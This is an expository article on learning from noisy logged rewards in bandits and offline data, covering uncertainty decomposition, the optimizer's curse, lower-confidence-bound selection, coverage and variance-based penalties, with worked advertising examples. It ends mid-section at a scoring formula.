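# Learning from noisy rewards in bandits and logged data

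## Logged rewards, noise and the two kinds of uncertainty

Learning from logged rewards means using a record of past choices, and the reward that followed each one, to make better choices in future. This problem in statistics and machine learning arises wherever an organisation keeps such records. For example, a website stores which advertisement each visitor saw and whether the visitor clicked, and a hospital stores which treatment each patient had and how the patient fared. Each reward depends partly on the choice and partly on luck. An ad with two clicks in four showings may be very good, or it may be a poor ad that got two clicks by chance. A learner (here, an algorithm that turns a record into a rule for choosing) has to estimate which is more likely, and it has to handle cases sensibly when the record contains too little data to tell.

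### Bandits and logged records

The simplest mathematical model of the problem is the bandit. A learner picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that the name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler plays a machine with several arms, doesn't know the odds, and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. Their standard modern example is a website choosing which banner ad to show. Each ad is an arm, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the study of such problems to a 1933 paper by Thompson.

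A website usually has some information before it chooses an ad, such as which page the visitor is reading. This information is called the context, and a bandit problem that includes it is called a contextual bandit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes these problems by the fact that the action affects the reward but not which context comes next. For example, showing one visitor an ad for shoes does not change who arrives next. In chess, every move changes the positions that follow, so a bandit is the wrong model.

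Some notation will help. Write x for the context, a for the action and r for the reward. The expected reward q(x,a) is the average reward of action a in context x. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|x) of each action in each context. The value of a policy is the reward that it brings on average, over the contexts that turn up and the actions that it picks:

V(π) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) · q(x,a) ]

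Suppose that half of a site's visitors read about sport and half about cooking. Ad 1 draws clicks from 6% of the sports readers and 2% of the cooking readers, while ad 2 draws them from 3% and 5%. A policy that always shows ad 1 has a value of 4%. The best policy shows ad 1 to the sports readers and ad 2 to the cooking readers, and its value is 5.5%. Regret is the best policy's value minus the learned policy's value, so if the learned policy always shows ad 1, its regret is 1.5 percentage points. Regret compares expected rewards, so a lucky week for a bad policy does not reduce it. Researchers who study learning over many rounds often add up the regret of every round. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies learning from a fixed record and uses "simple regret", the shortfall of the one choice that the learner makes at the end. Regret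 has that meaning here.

The record itself has one row per past choice. In the form that Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, use, each row holds four things:

(xᵢ, aᵢ, pᵢ, rᵢ), where pᵢ = π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)

Here π₀ is the logging policy, the rule that chose the ads while the site collected the data. The propensity pᵢ is the probability with which that rule picked the ad the visitor saw. Some records lack propensities, for instance when human staff chose the ads and nobody knows the exact probabilities. Behnamnia and colleagues point out that an analyst must then estimate them, which adds further error.

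Such a record lacks most of the information one would want. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, contrast this "bandit feedback" with "full feedback", in which every row would hold the reward of every action. Someone who trains a program to recognise animals has full feedback, because the label "cat" on a photo also means that "dog" is wrong. A click on ad 1 doesn't show whether the same visitor would have clicked on ad 2.

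### Noise and ignorance

Two visitors read the same page and see the same ad, but only one clicks. This variation in reward for the same context and action is called reward noise, and the uncertainty it causes is called aleatoric uncertainty. The noise variance σ²(x,a) measures the size of this noise as the variance of the reward around its mean q(x,a). For a click with probability q, the noise variance is q(1−q), which is zero when everybody clicks or nobody does and peaks at 0.25 when q is one half.

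Epistemic uncertainty is the learner's uncertainty about q(x,a) itself. Someone who knew an ad's click rate exactly would have none, but still couldn't say whether the next visitor will click. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for predicted rewards, attributing aleatoric uncertainty to irreducible randomness in the environment and epistemic uncertainty to a lack of information. They say that a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should fall as the learner sees more samples from the same environment.

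These definitions depend on what "the same context" includes. Suppose that an ad's click rate is 50% because evening visitors always click and morning visitors never do. If the site does not record the hour, the clicks look random, however many rows it logs. Adding the hour to the context removes the noise. Some disputes over the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty start from the fact that a better description of each row can sometimes remove reward noise, while more rows cannot.

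The two uncertainties add up. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantities θ (the click rates, in this case), and the record D turns the prior into a posterior. The variance of the next reward, given everything in the record, then splits into two terms:

Var[r | x,a,D] = E[ σ²_θ(x,a) | D ] + Var[ q_θ(x,a) | D ]

The left side is the predictive variance. The first term on the right is the expected noise variance, averaged over the values of θ that are plausible given the record. The second term, the epistemic part, is the variance of the expected reward across those values. The proof starts with a fixed θ, for which the average of r² is σ²_θ + q_θ². Averaging over the posterior gives E[σ²_θ] + E[q_θ²]. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, (E[q_θ])², leaves E[σ²_θ] plus the variance of q_θ. This rule is called the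 law of total variance, and *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (2021) states it for any two random variables. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, use it to split the uncertainty of a language model that makes predictions from examples in its prompt.

### Two ads with the same average

One ad might have 2 clicks in 4 showings and another 200 clicks in 400, so that both average one half. (Real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic short.) If the learner began with a uniform prior, it treated every click rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives the rule for updating that prior.

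After S clicks and F showings without a click, the posterior is Beta(S+1, F+1), from a standard family of distributions over the range from 0 to 1. The first ad has a Beta(3,3) posterior and the second a Beta(201,201) posterior. The table splits the variance for both ads and for a third that the site has never shown.

| Record | Estimated click rate | Predictive variance | Expected noise variance | Epistemic variance |
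|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2 clicks in 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.214 | 0.036 |
| 200 clicks in 400 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.0006 |

The predictive variance is the same in every row because, for a reward that is either 0 or 1, the two terms always sum to m(1−m), where m is the estimated click rate, here 0.5. A learner that used only this variance could not distinguish an ad with 400 showings from an ad with none. The epistemic term does differ between them. With a uniform prior and n showings, it equals m(1−m)/(n+3), which is 0.25/7 for the first ad and 0.25/403 for the second.

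The noise column rises as data comes in because the estimate of the ad's noise changes, though the true noise does not. With four showings, click rates near 0 and near 1 are still plausible, and clicks are less noisy at those rates, so the average noise over all plausible rates is below 0.25. *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) makes the same split for yes-or-no outcomes, and there too the aleatoric part is largest when the success probability is probably close to one half. Jayasekera and colleagues treat the first term as an estimator of the true noise that converges to it as the record grows, provided that the learner's model of the data is correct.

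The difference matters once there is a third ad. Suppose the site knows that this ad's click rate is 60%. The first ad still has about a 32% chance of being better, while the second has less than one chance in 10,000. The first ad also has a 32% chance of a click rate below 40%.

Jayasekera and colleagues also give a version of the split that measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. In that version, the epistemic part is also the amount of information about θ that one more observation would provide on average. This is about 0.11 bits for the ad with four showings and about 0.002 bits for the ad with 400. A fifth showing of the first ad would therefore provide, on average, about sixty times as much information as a 401st showing of the second.

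### How noise slows learning

The uncertainty about an action's average reward is separate from the noise in individual rewards, but depends on it. If each reward varies independently with variance σ², the sum of n rewards has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and a typical error of σ/√n. For an ad with a click rate of one half, σ is 0.5, so the typical error is 0.25 after four showings and 0.025 after 400, a tenfold reduction from a hundred times the data. Xiao and colleagues use the same rate for fixed records, where the average reward of an action that appears n times can be estimated to within an error of order 1/√n.

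A case with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, which Jayasekera and colleagues work out, shows the link in one formula. If the prior variance of an action's expected reward is σ₀² and the noise variance is σ², the epistemic variance after n rewards is

1 / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

The predictive variance is the epistemic variance plus the noise variance σ². More data reduces only the epistemic part, so the predictive variance falls towards σ² but never below it. The noise variance also determines how many rewards the learner needs to reduce the epistemic part. If the prior and noise variances are both 1, four rewards reduce the epistemic variance from 1 to 0.2. If the noise variance is 25 instead, the same reduction takes 100 rewards.

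At realistic click rates, averaging out the noise takes a lot of data. If two ads have true click rates of 5% and 6%, then after 1,000 showings of each, the difference between their averages has a typical error of about one percentage point, as large as the true difference. Halving that error takes four times the data, or 4,000 showings of each ad.

### Where reward noise comes from

This arithmetic assumes that the noise has zero mean and finite variance, and logged rewards can violate either assumption. Zero-mean noise pushes single rewards above and below q(x,a) and cancels out in a long average. Heavy-tailed noise produces very large values often enough that its variance may be infinite, in which case the σ/√n rule fails. An error that shifts the average, such as logging software that loses one click in five, makes the learner's estimate wrong however many rows it has.

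Behnamnia and colleagues show how poorly a plain average can perform when rewards have heavy tails. They repeatedly drew samples from a Pareto distribution with a true mean of 1 and infinite variance, and averaged each sample. Over 10,000 repeats, the variance of the average was 1.54 with ten samples and 0.84 with 10,000 samples. If the distribution had finite variance, this thousandfold increase in data would have cut the variance of the average a thousandfold. A few runs with extremely large draws dominate these figures. In a typical run, the average does get closer to 1 as the sample grows, but more slowly than at the usual σ/√n rate. Monetary rewards can have heavy tails, unlike clicks, which are worth only 0 or 1. Behnamnia and colleagues give financial markets and web advertising as examples of where heavy-tailed rewards occur.

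Lost clicks cause a different problem because they bias the estimated click rate. If an ad's true click rate is 50% and the software drops a fifth of the clicks, the logged rate settles at 40%. After 400,000 showings, the formula for the epistemic part gives a tiny value even though the estimate is 10 percentage points too low. The total-variance split measures epistemic uncertainty only within a model of the data, so it misses logging errors that the model doesn't include.

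Behnamnia and colleagues list three sources of noise, taken from *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018). Inherent noise comes from the physical conditions in which feedback is collected, as when temperature and lighting affect a robot's sensors. Application noise comes from people, as when several instructors give a learning machine very different feedback on the same behaviour. Adversarial noise comes from someone tampering with the feedback on purpose. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with attackers who altered a video game's images rather than its scores, which is a little off the point, but they also mention attackers who reverse the reward value that a sensor reports.

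The list groups noise by source, but the source doesn't determine how the noise affects an average. A sensor's errors, for example, may cancel out or may all be in the same direction. Wang and colleagues say that disagreement among instructors can lead to biased rewards. The list also omits the most obvious source of noise in the advertising case, which is differences between people. Even with perfect software and no attacker, two visitors in the same context will respond differently to the same ad. These differences produce all the noise in the two-ads example.

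### What an offline learner cannot do

An online learner sees the reward for each action before choosing the next, so it can learn more about an uncertain action by trying it. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has tried two actions 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with 2 successes. The first action has the best average and the second is almost certainly worse, but the third still has about an 18% chance of being the best. Russo and colleagues argue that an agent with many choices ahead should try the third action, because it will benefit from the discovery for a long time if the action turns out to be good.

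An offline learner could have the same numbers and compute the same 18%, but it couldn't collect more data to find out. Xiao and colleagues define the problem as learning from a fixed set of past experience, with no further interaction with the environment. If the learner overrates an ad because of a few lucky clicks, it can't show the ad again to correct the mistake before committing to a policy.

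How much an offline learner can know about an action therefore depends on the logging policy. Suppose a record has 10,000 rows from a single context, and the logging policy showed one ad 99.9% of the time and another 0.1%. The second ad appears in about ten rows. If both ads have click rates near 5%, the typical error of the second ad's average is about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the click rate, while the first ad's is about 0.2 points. An online learner could reduce the second ad's error to about 0.7 points by showing it another 1,000 times, but an offline learner can't collect more data.

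A record's coverage is how often it contains the actions that a given policy would take. Many theoretical results assume a minimum level of coverage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, for example, require the logging policy to give every action at least some fixed positive probability in every context, so that a long enough record has enough rows for each action in each context. Real logging policies often break this condition. If a site believes an ad is bad for sports readers, it doesn't show it to them, so the record has no rows for that ad with those readers. The learner can guess from similar ads or readers, if it has a model of how they relate, or it can fall back on its prior. It must still rank the untested ad against the others, and the ranking will depend on whether it uses each estimate as it is or first adjusts it for uncertainty, for instance with a confidence bound.

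## Why the highest average misleads, and choosing by a lower confidence bound

The simplest way to choose an action from logged data is the greedy rule, which averages each action's rewards and picks the action with the highest average. It works well when every action has many rows. When some actions have only a few, the highest average often belongs to an action whose few rewards happened to be high. A learner can avoid most of these mistakes by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each average before comparing actions.

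### How often noise reverses a ranking

Take two actions whose expected rewards differ by Δ, and suppose that their rewards have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the record holds n₁ rewards for the better action and n₂ for the worse one, the two averages have variances σ²/n₁ and σ²/n₂. The variance of the difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the gap between the averages has mean Δ and standard deviation σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The greedy rule picks the worse action when this gap comes out negative, which happens with probability

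Φ( −Δ / (σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

With a gap of 0.1 and 25 rewards for each action, the probability of a wrong ranking is about 0.02% if σ is 0.1 and 36% if σ is 1. Reducing the 36% to 5% takes about 540 rewards for each action.

The smaller of the two counts matters more. If the better action has 10,000 rewards instead of 25 and the worse one still has 25, the 36% falls only to 31%, because the worse action's average still has a typical error of 0.2.

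### The optimizer's curse

More actions make the problem worse. The greedy rule picks the action with the highest estimate, which can be high because the action is good or because the estimate's error is large and positive. The largest error tends to grow with the number of estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the resulting bias its name. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 30 such options, the highest would average about 2.

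The bias does not require Gaussian errors. Let q̂(a) be the estimate of action a's true value q(a), a* the best action and â the action with the highest estimate. Since q̂(â) ≥ q̂(a*) and q̂(a*) is unbiased, q̂(â) is on average at least q(a*). No action is worth more than q(a*), so the chosen action's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. It is strictly higher on average whenever noise can change which action has the highest estimate.

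This overestimate does not always reduce the reward. In the example with three worthless options, every choice is equally good, and the only harm is disappointment. If one option is far better than the rest, it is usually chosen anyway. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. The curse is most harmful when a good option has a precise estimate and many worse ones have noisy estimates.

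### One good ad and twenty poor ones

Suppose a site has shown one ad 10,000 times, and its true click rate is 60%. The site has also shown 20 other ads twice each, and all of these have a true click rate of 40%. The good ad's average will be very close to 0.6. A given poor ad gets two clicks in two showings with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so the probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.16)²⁰ ≈ 0.97

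That ad has an average of 1, so the greedy rule chooses it. Its average implies that every visitor will click, but only 40% do. The good ad would have gotten clicks from 60%. Showing the good ad another million times before choosing would not help, because its average is already accurate. Adding 20 more poor ads with two showings each would raise the probability of choosing a poor ad to 99.9%.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that this kind of failure can occur at any sample size. For every record length N of at least 500 and every ε below 0.3, they construct a bandit in which the logging policy picks the best action about 91% of the time, yet the greedy rule's expected regret is at least ε. Up to a final rescaling of ε, the best action always gives a reward of 2ε. Each of about N³ other actions gives 2.1ε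 or 0 with equal probability. There are so many that those in the record almost always appear only once. If that one reward is 2.1ε, the action's average is higher than the best action's 2ε. With 500 rows, the record almost certainly contains at least 20 actions that appear once, and the chance that 20 such actions all give 0 is about one in a million.

The construction needs 125 million actions for a record of 500 rows, and the number of actions grows with the record. But if the set of actions is fixed and the logging policy tries all of them, the greedy rule eventually finds the best one. The theorem covers the worst problem for each record length, so it rules out any guarantee for the greedy rule that depends only on how often the best action appears.

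A Bayesian learner can correct the bias by ranking actions by their posterior means. The choice depends only on the record, which the posterior already takes into account, so the chosen action's posterior mean is right on average. This requires a prior that fits the actions. The uniform prior from the earlier ad example fits poorly here, because it gives an ad with two clicks in two showings an estimate of 75%, still above the good ad's 60%. A prior centred on 40% with the weight of ten showings would give (4 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 50%, and the learner would choose the good ad.

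A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates such a prior from the other ads in the record. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis and that a similar article did so a year later.

### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

The lower confidence bound (LCB) rule needs no prior. It asks how low an action's expected reward could plausibly be, given the number of rows, and picks the action for which this figure is highest. For K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the version that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse works as follows:

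1. Choose a failure probability δ, such as 0.05.
2. For each action, count its rows N(a) and compute its average reward q̂(a).
3. Compute the penalty b(a) = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2N(a)) ).
4. Pick the action with the highest q̂(a) − b(a).

An action with no rows gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as stated in Maurer and Pontil (2009), *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the average by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. The same bound applies to how far the true mean falls below the average. With K actions and two directions, there are 2K bounds that could fail, so the LCB rule uses a failure probability of δ/(2K) for each. The penalty becomes √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)), and all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Because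 the logarithm grows slowly, going from 21 actions to 2,100 raises every penalty by only about 30%.

For the 21 ads with δ = 0.05, the good ad's penalty is 0.018 and its lower bound is about 0.582. An ad with two clicks in two showings has a penalty of 1.297 and a lower bound of −0.297, so the LCB rule picks the good ad. Since a click rate can't be negative, two showings give no useful lower bound at this level of confidence. An ad would need 20 clicks in 20 showings before its lower bound exceeded the good ad's. An ad with a 40% click rate has about a one in 100 million chance of doing that.

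The rule picks the well-tested ad here however many clicks each ad gets, because the lower bound is at most −0.297 for an ad with two showings and at least −0.018 for an ad with 10,000. It would therefore also have picked the well-tested ad if that ad's click rate had been 5%. People disagree about whether that much caution is sensible.

### Why only the best action needs coverage

The LCB rule comes with a guarantee that its regret is at most twice the penalty on the best action. The proof is short. Suppose that all the confidence bounds hold, so that every q̂(a) is within b(a) of q(a). Then

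q(a*) ≤ q̂(a*) + b(a*)
= [q̂(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*)
≤ [q̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a*)
≤ q(â) + 2b(a*)

The first line uses the upper confidence bound on the best action. The second line only rearranges terms. The third holds because the rule chose â for its lower bound, which is therefore at least as high as that of a*. The last uses the fact that the chosen action's lower bound is below its true value. Moving q(â) to the left gives

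q(a*) − q(â) ≤ 2b(a*)

The chosen action's penalty b(â) no longer appears. The learner may have picked an action with few rows, but only if its lower bound was high enough, and a lucky high average with a large penalty would not meet that condition. In the ad example, the bound is 3.7 percentage points, and poorly tested ads affect it only through the number K inside the logarithm.

The same argument for the greedy rule ends differently. The greedy choice has the highest average, so the best that one can derive is

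q(a*) − q(â) ≤ b(a*) + b(â)

â can be the action with the largest penalty, so the guarantee is useful only with good data on every action. For the 21 ads, this bound is 0.018 + 1.297 = 1.315, which exceeds the largest possible regret.

The LCB proof also works with any action a in place of a*, so the chosen action is worse than a by at most 2b(a). Suppose one of the 20 rarely shown ads had a true click rate of 90%. The LCB rule would not choose it and would lose 30 percentage points of reward, but it would still choose an ad at most 3.7 points worse than the one with 10,000 showings. A site that has used one policy for years therefore has some protection against replacing it with something much worse, but no guarantee of finding an excellent ad that the old policy rarely showed.

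Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general version of this asymmetry. Their theorem covers any learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value V̂, however it obtained the estimates:

regret ≤ min over π of { [V(π*) − V(π)] + [V(π) − V̂(π)] } + max over π of { V̂(π) − V(π) }

The minimum is small if there is at least one good policy π whose value the learner does not badly underestimate. The maximum is the largest overestimate of any policy, so one bad overestimate can spoil the guarantee. Underestimating a poor policy does no harm. A pessimistic learner therefore accepts more underestimates in exchange for fewer overestimates.

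In the ad example, the two brackets inside the minimum add up to V(π*) − V̂(π), which is lowest for the lucky ad, at 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The largest overestimate is 0.6, so the theorem bounds the regret at 0.2, which is exactly the greedy rule's regret. A learner can't compute this bound because it doesn't know the true values. For greedy learning, Buckman and colleagues therefore replace the estimation errors with upper bounds on their size, much as in b(a*) + b(â) above, and the result can be loose. They acknowledge that greedy learning does not always do as badly as this second bound permits, but they expect it to come close on most real tasks. They argue that such tasks have a huge number of bad policies and few good ones, and that the record has little data on most policies. A greedy learner will then overestimate several policies, and the one it picks will probably be bad. This is a plausibility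 argument, though they also cite the overestimated values that researchers have often seen in deep reinforcement learning.

Buckman and colleagues also study a less cautious learner, which multiplies the penalty by a number α between 0 and 1. In their bound, the uncertainty about a good policy is then multiplied by (1 + α) and the largest uncertainty about any policy by (1 − α). Setting α = 0 gives the greedy bound, and setting α = 1 removes the term for the largest uncertainty. The bound never gets worse as α rises, yet they say that the best value generally lies between the two extremes. A worst-case guarantee is a poor guide to setting α because it doesn't account for the good but uncertain actions that a less cautious learner would sometimes find.

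### Coverage and the speed of learning

The penalty on the best action depends on how often that action appears in the record. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, C*. In a bandit with a single context, C* is 1 divided by the probability that the logging policy picks the best action. It equals 1 if the logging policy always picks the best action and 20 if it does so 5% of the time. In the earlier record of 10,000 rows, where one ad was shown 99.9% of the time, C* is about 1.001 if that ad is the better one and 1,000 if the other ad is.

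With several contexts, C* is the largest value of the ratio ρ(x)/μ(x, a*(x)) over all contexts x. Here ρ(x) is how often x will occur in future, and μ(x, a*(x)) is the expected share of logged rows that pair x with its best action, a*(x). If each context is as common in the record as it will be in future, the ratio for x is again 1 divided by the logging policy's probability of choosing the best action in that context. Many earlier guarantees used a stricter coefficient that takes the maximum over all policies, so a record with no rows for some terrible action would fail the condition.

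A record of N rows contains about N/C* rows for the best action. Putting that count into the proof's 2b(a*) gives an expected regret of order

√( C* · ln(2NK) / N )

where δ has been set to 1/N and N is at least 8C* ln N. Leaving out the constants and the logarithm, the record with 99.9% of its showings on one ad gives √(1.001/10,000), or 0.01, if that ad is better, and √(1,000/10,000), or 0.32, if the rare one is.

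No rule can do much better in the second case. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this with two actions, a common one whose expected reward is one half and a rare one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. The rare action has only about N/C* rows, so the data can't reliably reveal a difference smaller than about √(C*/N), and any learner will often choose the wrong action in one of the two versions. When C* is at least 2, the LCB rule's worst-case performance is therefore the best possible, up to a logarithmic factor.

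When C* is below 2, the best action fills more than half of the record on average, and a cruder rule that ignores the rewards and copies the most frequent action has a better guarantee. This rule errs only if the best action happens to fill less than half of the rows, and the probability of that falls exponentially with N. For C* = 1.5, the regret bound is about 0.3% after 100 rows. If C* is above 2, the most frequent action may be a bad one, and copying it then fails completely.

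A learner that doesn't know C* can't get both benefits from the LCB rule. A very large penalty makes the rule choose the action that appears most often in the data, and a very small one makes it choose the action with the highest average. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting gives the best rate both at C* = 1.5 and at C* = 6.

Adding contexts changes the picture. The table gives the rates for N rows and S contexts, without constants and logarithms.

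| Problem | Coverage | Regret bound for LCB | Best possible in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One context | C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| One context | 1 < C* < 2 | √(C*/N) | Exponentially small in N |
| Two or more contexts | Any C* ≥ 1 | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N |

With two or more contexts, the LCB rule matches the best possible rate without knowing C*. The S/N term arises because a context that occurs about once in N visits has a fair chance of being absent from the data, and no rule can then identify the best action there. The other term contains C*−1 instead of C* because, as Rashidinejad and colleagues explain, the LCB rule makes almost no mistakes in a context where the best action has at least ten times as many rows as all the others together. The best action's penalty there is so much smaller that the rule picks it almost regardless of the rewards.

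Copying the most frequent action in each context no longer works reliably, even when C* is below 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct cases in which the regret of this method never falls below C*−1, however long the record. Such cases arise only when the proportions of contexts in the record differ from those in future. If the proportions were the same, a C* below 2 would mean that the record contains the best action more than half the time in every context.

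These results describe how regret shrinks with data, but their constants are better suited to proofs than to practice. For contextual bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse the penalty √(2000 · ln(2SK/δ)/N(x,a)). With two contexts, two actions and δ = 0.05, an action needs more than 10,000 rows in a context before its penalty drops below 1, the full range of the reward. In practice, one would use a smaller constant and lose the exact guarantee.

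### A penalty that uses the measured noise

Hoeffding's penalty depends on the number of rows but not on how noisy the rewards are. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, and Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes this worst case for every action. As the misranking formula shows, 25 rewards can be plenty for an action whose rewards vary little and far too few for one whose rewards vary a lot.

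The obvious improvement is to measure the variance. Maurer and Pontil prove a bound, known as the empirical Bernstein bound, that uses the sample variance V of the n rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average is off in a given direction by at most

√( 2V · ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

The first term is small for actions whose rewards vary little. The second covers the risk that the sample variance is too low by chance. For example, an ad with two clicks in two showings has a sample variance of zero, so the first term is zero. A learner that used only this term would estimate a click rate of 100% with no margin for error. With δ = 0.05, the second term is 8.6 at two showings, which is large enough to prevent that mistake.

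The table compares the two penalties for a quiet action, whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a noisy one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both penalties are for a one-sided bound on a single action, with δ = 0.05.

| Rewards logged | Hoeffding, either action | Empirical Bernstein, quiet action | Empirical Bernstein, noisy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.245 | 0.413 | 0.630 |
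| 100 | 0.122 | 0.114 | 0.223 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.014 |

With 25 rewards, the second term of the variance-based penalty dominates, and Hoeffding's penalty is smaller for both actions. From about 100 rewards on, the variance-based penalty is smaller for the quiet action, and by 10,000 it is less than a third of Hoeffding's. For the noisy action, the variance-based penalty is larger at every sample size in the table, because the action has the variance that Hoeffding's inequality assumes and the penalty must also allow for error in estimating that variance. It is more than twice Hoeffding's at 25 rewards and less than a fifth larger at 10,000. Clicks at realistic rates have fairly low variance. An ad with a 5% click rate has a variance of 0.0475, and after 10,000 showings its variance-based penalty is a little over half of Hoeffding's.

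Any penalty that bounds every action's error can replace Hoeffding's in the LCB proof, because the proof never uses the formula for b. The regret is still at most twice the penalty on the best action, so a variance-based penalty helps most when the best action's rewards vary little. Maurer and Pontil studied the related problem of choosing among prediction rules by their average loss plus a multiple of √(V/n). They found that if a best rule has zero variance, the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/n. They also give an example of this kind in which the excess loss from choosing by the average alone falls no faster than 1/√n.

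The type of penalty can change which action we choose. Suppose that the quiet action averages 0.50 and the noisy one 0.52, each over 1,000 rewards. Hoeffding's penalty is the same for both, so we choose the noisy action, as we would under the greedy rule. With a variance-based penalty, the lower bounds are 0.483 for the quiet action and 0.468 for the noisy one, so we choose the quiet action. It has the higher guaranteed reward, but a learner with no prior preference would put the probability that the noisy action is better at about 89%. Maurer and Pontil themselves question preferring the quiet action, since a noisy average is as likely to be too low as too high.

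### When actions share features

So far, each pair of context and action has had its own average, and rows for one ad have revealed nothing about another. Real records have too many combinations for that. The usual remedy is to describe each pair by a list of d numbers, its features φ(x,a), and to assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

q(x,a) = φ(x,a)ᵀθ

The learner estimates the weights θ by least squares, which picks the weights that best fit the logged rewards. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, describe the corresponding LCB rule, which they credit to Jin and colleagues. In each context it picks the action with the highest

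φ(x,a)ᵀθ̂ − β · √( φ(x,a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(x,a) )

Here θ̂ is the estimate of θ, Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the logged rows, and β sets the level of caution. The square root is large when the logged rows vary little in the direction of φ(x,a). If each pair (x,a) has its own feature, the square root reduces to a multiple of 1/√N(x,a), and the rule becomes the ordinary LCB rule.

Suppose a site's ads can include a video, a discount or both, and each adds a fixed amount to a basic click rate. The record has 1,000 showings each of the plain ad, the video ad and the discount ad, but none of an ad with both. The estimate for that ad is the video average plus the discount average minus the plain average. If the three ads are equally noisy, this estimate has three times the variance of a single average, so its typical error is about 1.7 times as large. The linear penalty is larger by exactly the same factor.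 The site can therefore choose an ad it has never shown if the ad's predicted click rate is high enough. If the site had only shown videos and discounts together, it could not separate their effects using the record, and Σ would have no inverse. Li and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, which leaves a large penalty on the unseen combinations.

The proof of the guarantee carries over to whole policies. If V̂ is an estimate that never exceeds a policy's true value V, and π̂ is the policy with the highest V̂, then Li and colleagues split the regret into three parts:

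V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest estimate, and the last is at most zero because the estimate is pessimistic. Only the underestimate of the best policy remains. The split applies to any pessimistic estimate of value, including one built from importance weights. For linear rewards, the record must have enough variation in the feature directions that the best policy uses, but it need not contain that policy's actions.

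The rule above penalises each context and action separately, as if the estimate could be too high everywhere at once. Since the same weights θ apply in every context, Li and colleagues also consider scoring each policy by the lowest average value it could have under any plausible θ. Errors in different contexts then partly cancel, which gives a tighter guarantee. But the learner must know how often each context will occur in future, whereas the guarantee for separate penalties holds for any mix of contexts.

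The version that Li and colleagues recommend has the strongest guarantee of the rules they study, up to logarithmic factors. They acknowledge the drawback that this guarantee depends on the coordinates in which the analyst writes the features. Rotating the coordinates can change the bound by a factor of up to √d, even though the set of possible reward functions stays the same.

All these penalties depend on the linear model being correct. If a video and a discount together attract far fewer clicks than their separate effects suggest, the estimate for the combined ad will be too high, and the penalty will not account for this error. Showing the three logged ads more often would shrink the penalty but not the error. A neural network can represent such interactions, but it learns its own features from the data, so the learner needs another way to compute the penalty.

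## Whether caution is the right rule

The LCB rule is safe when the record covers the best action well, but it isn't necessarily better than alternatives such as the greedy rule and the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. The UCB rule adds the penalty to each average instead of subtracting it, so it favours the actions with the least data. On some records it makes the best choice, even though favouring those actions seems odd when the learner can't gather more data.

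### The same worst case for all three rules

Xiao and colleagues put the three rules into one family. An action with n(a) rows gets the score

q̂(a) + α/√n(a)

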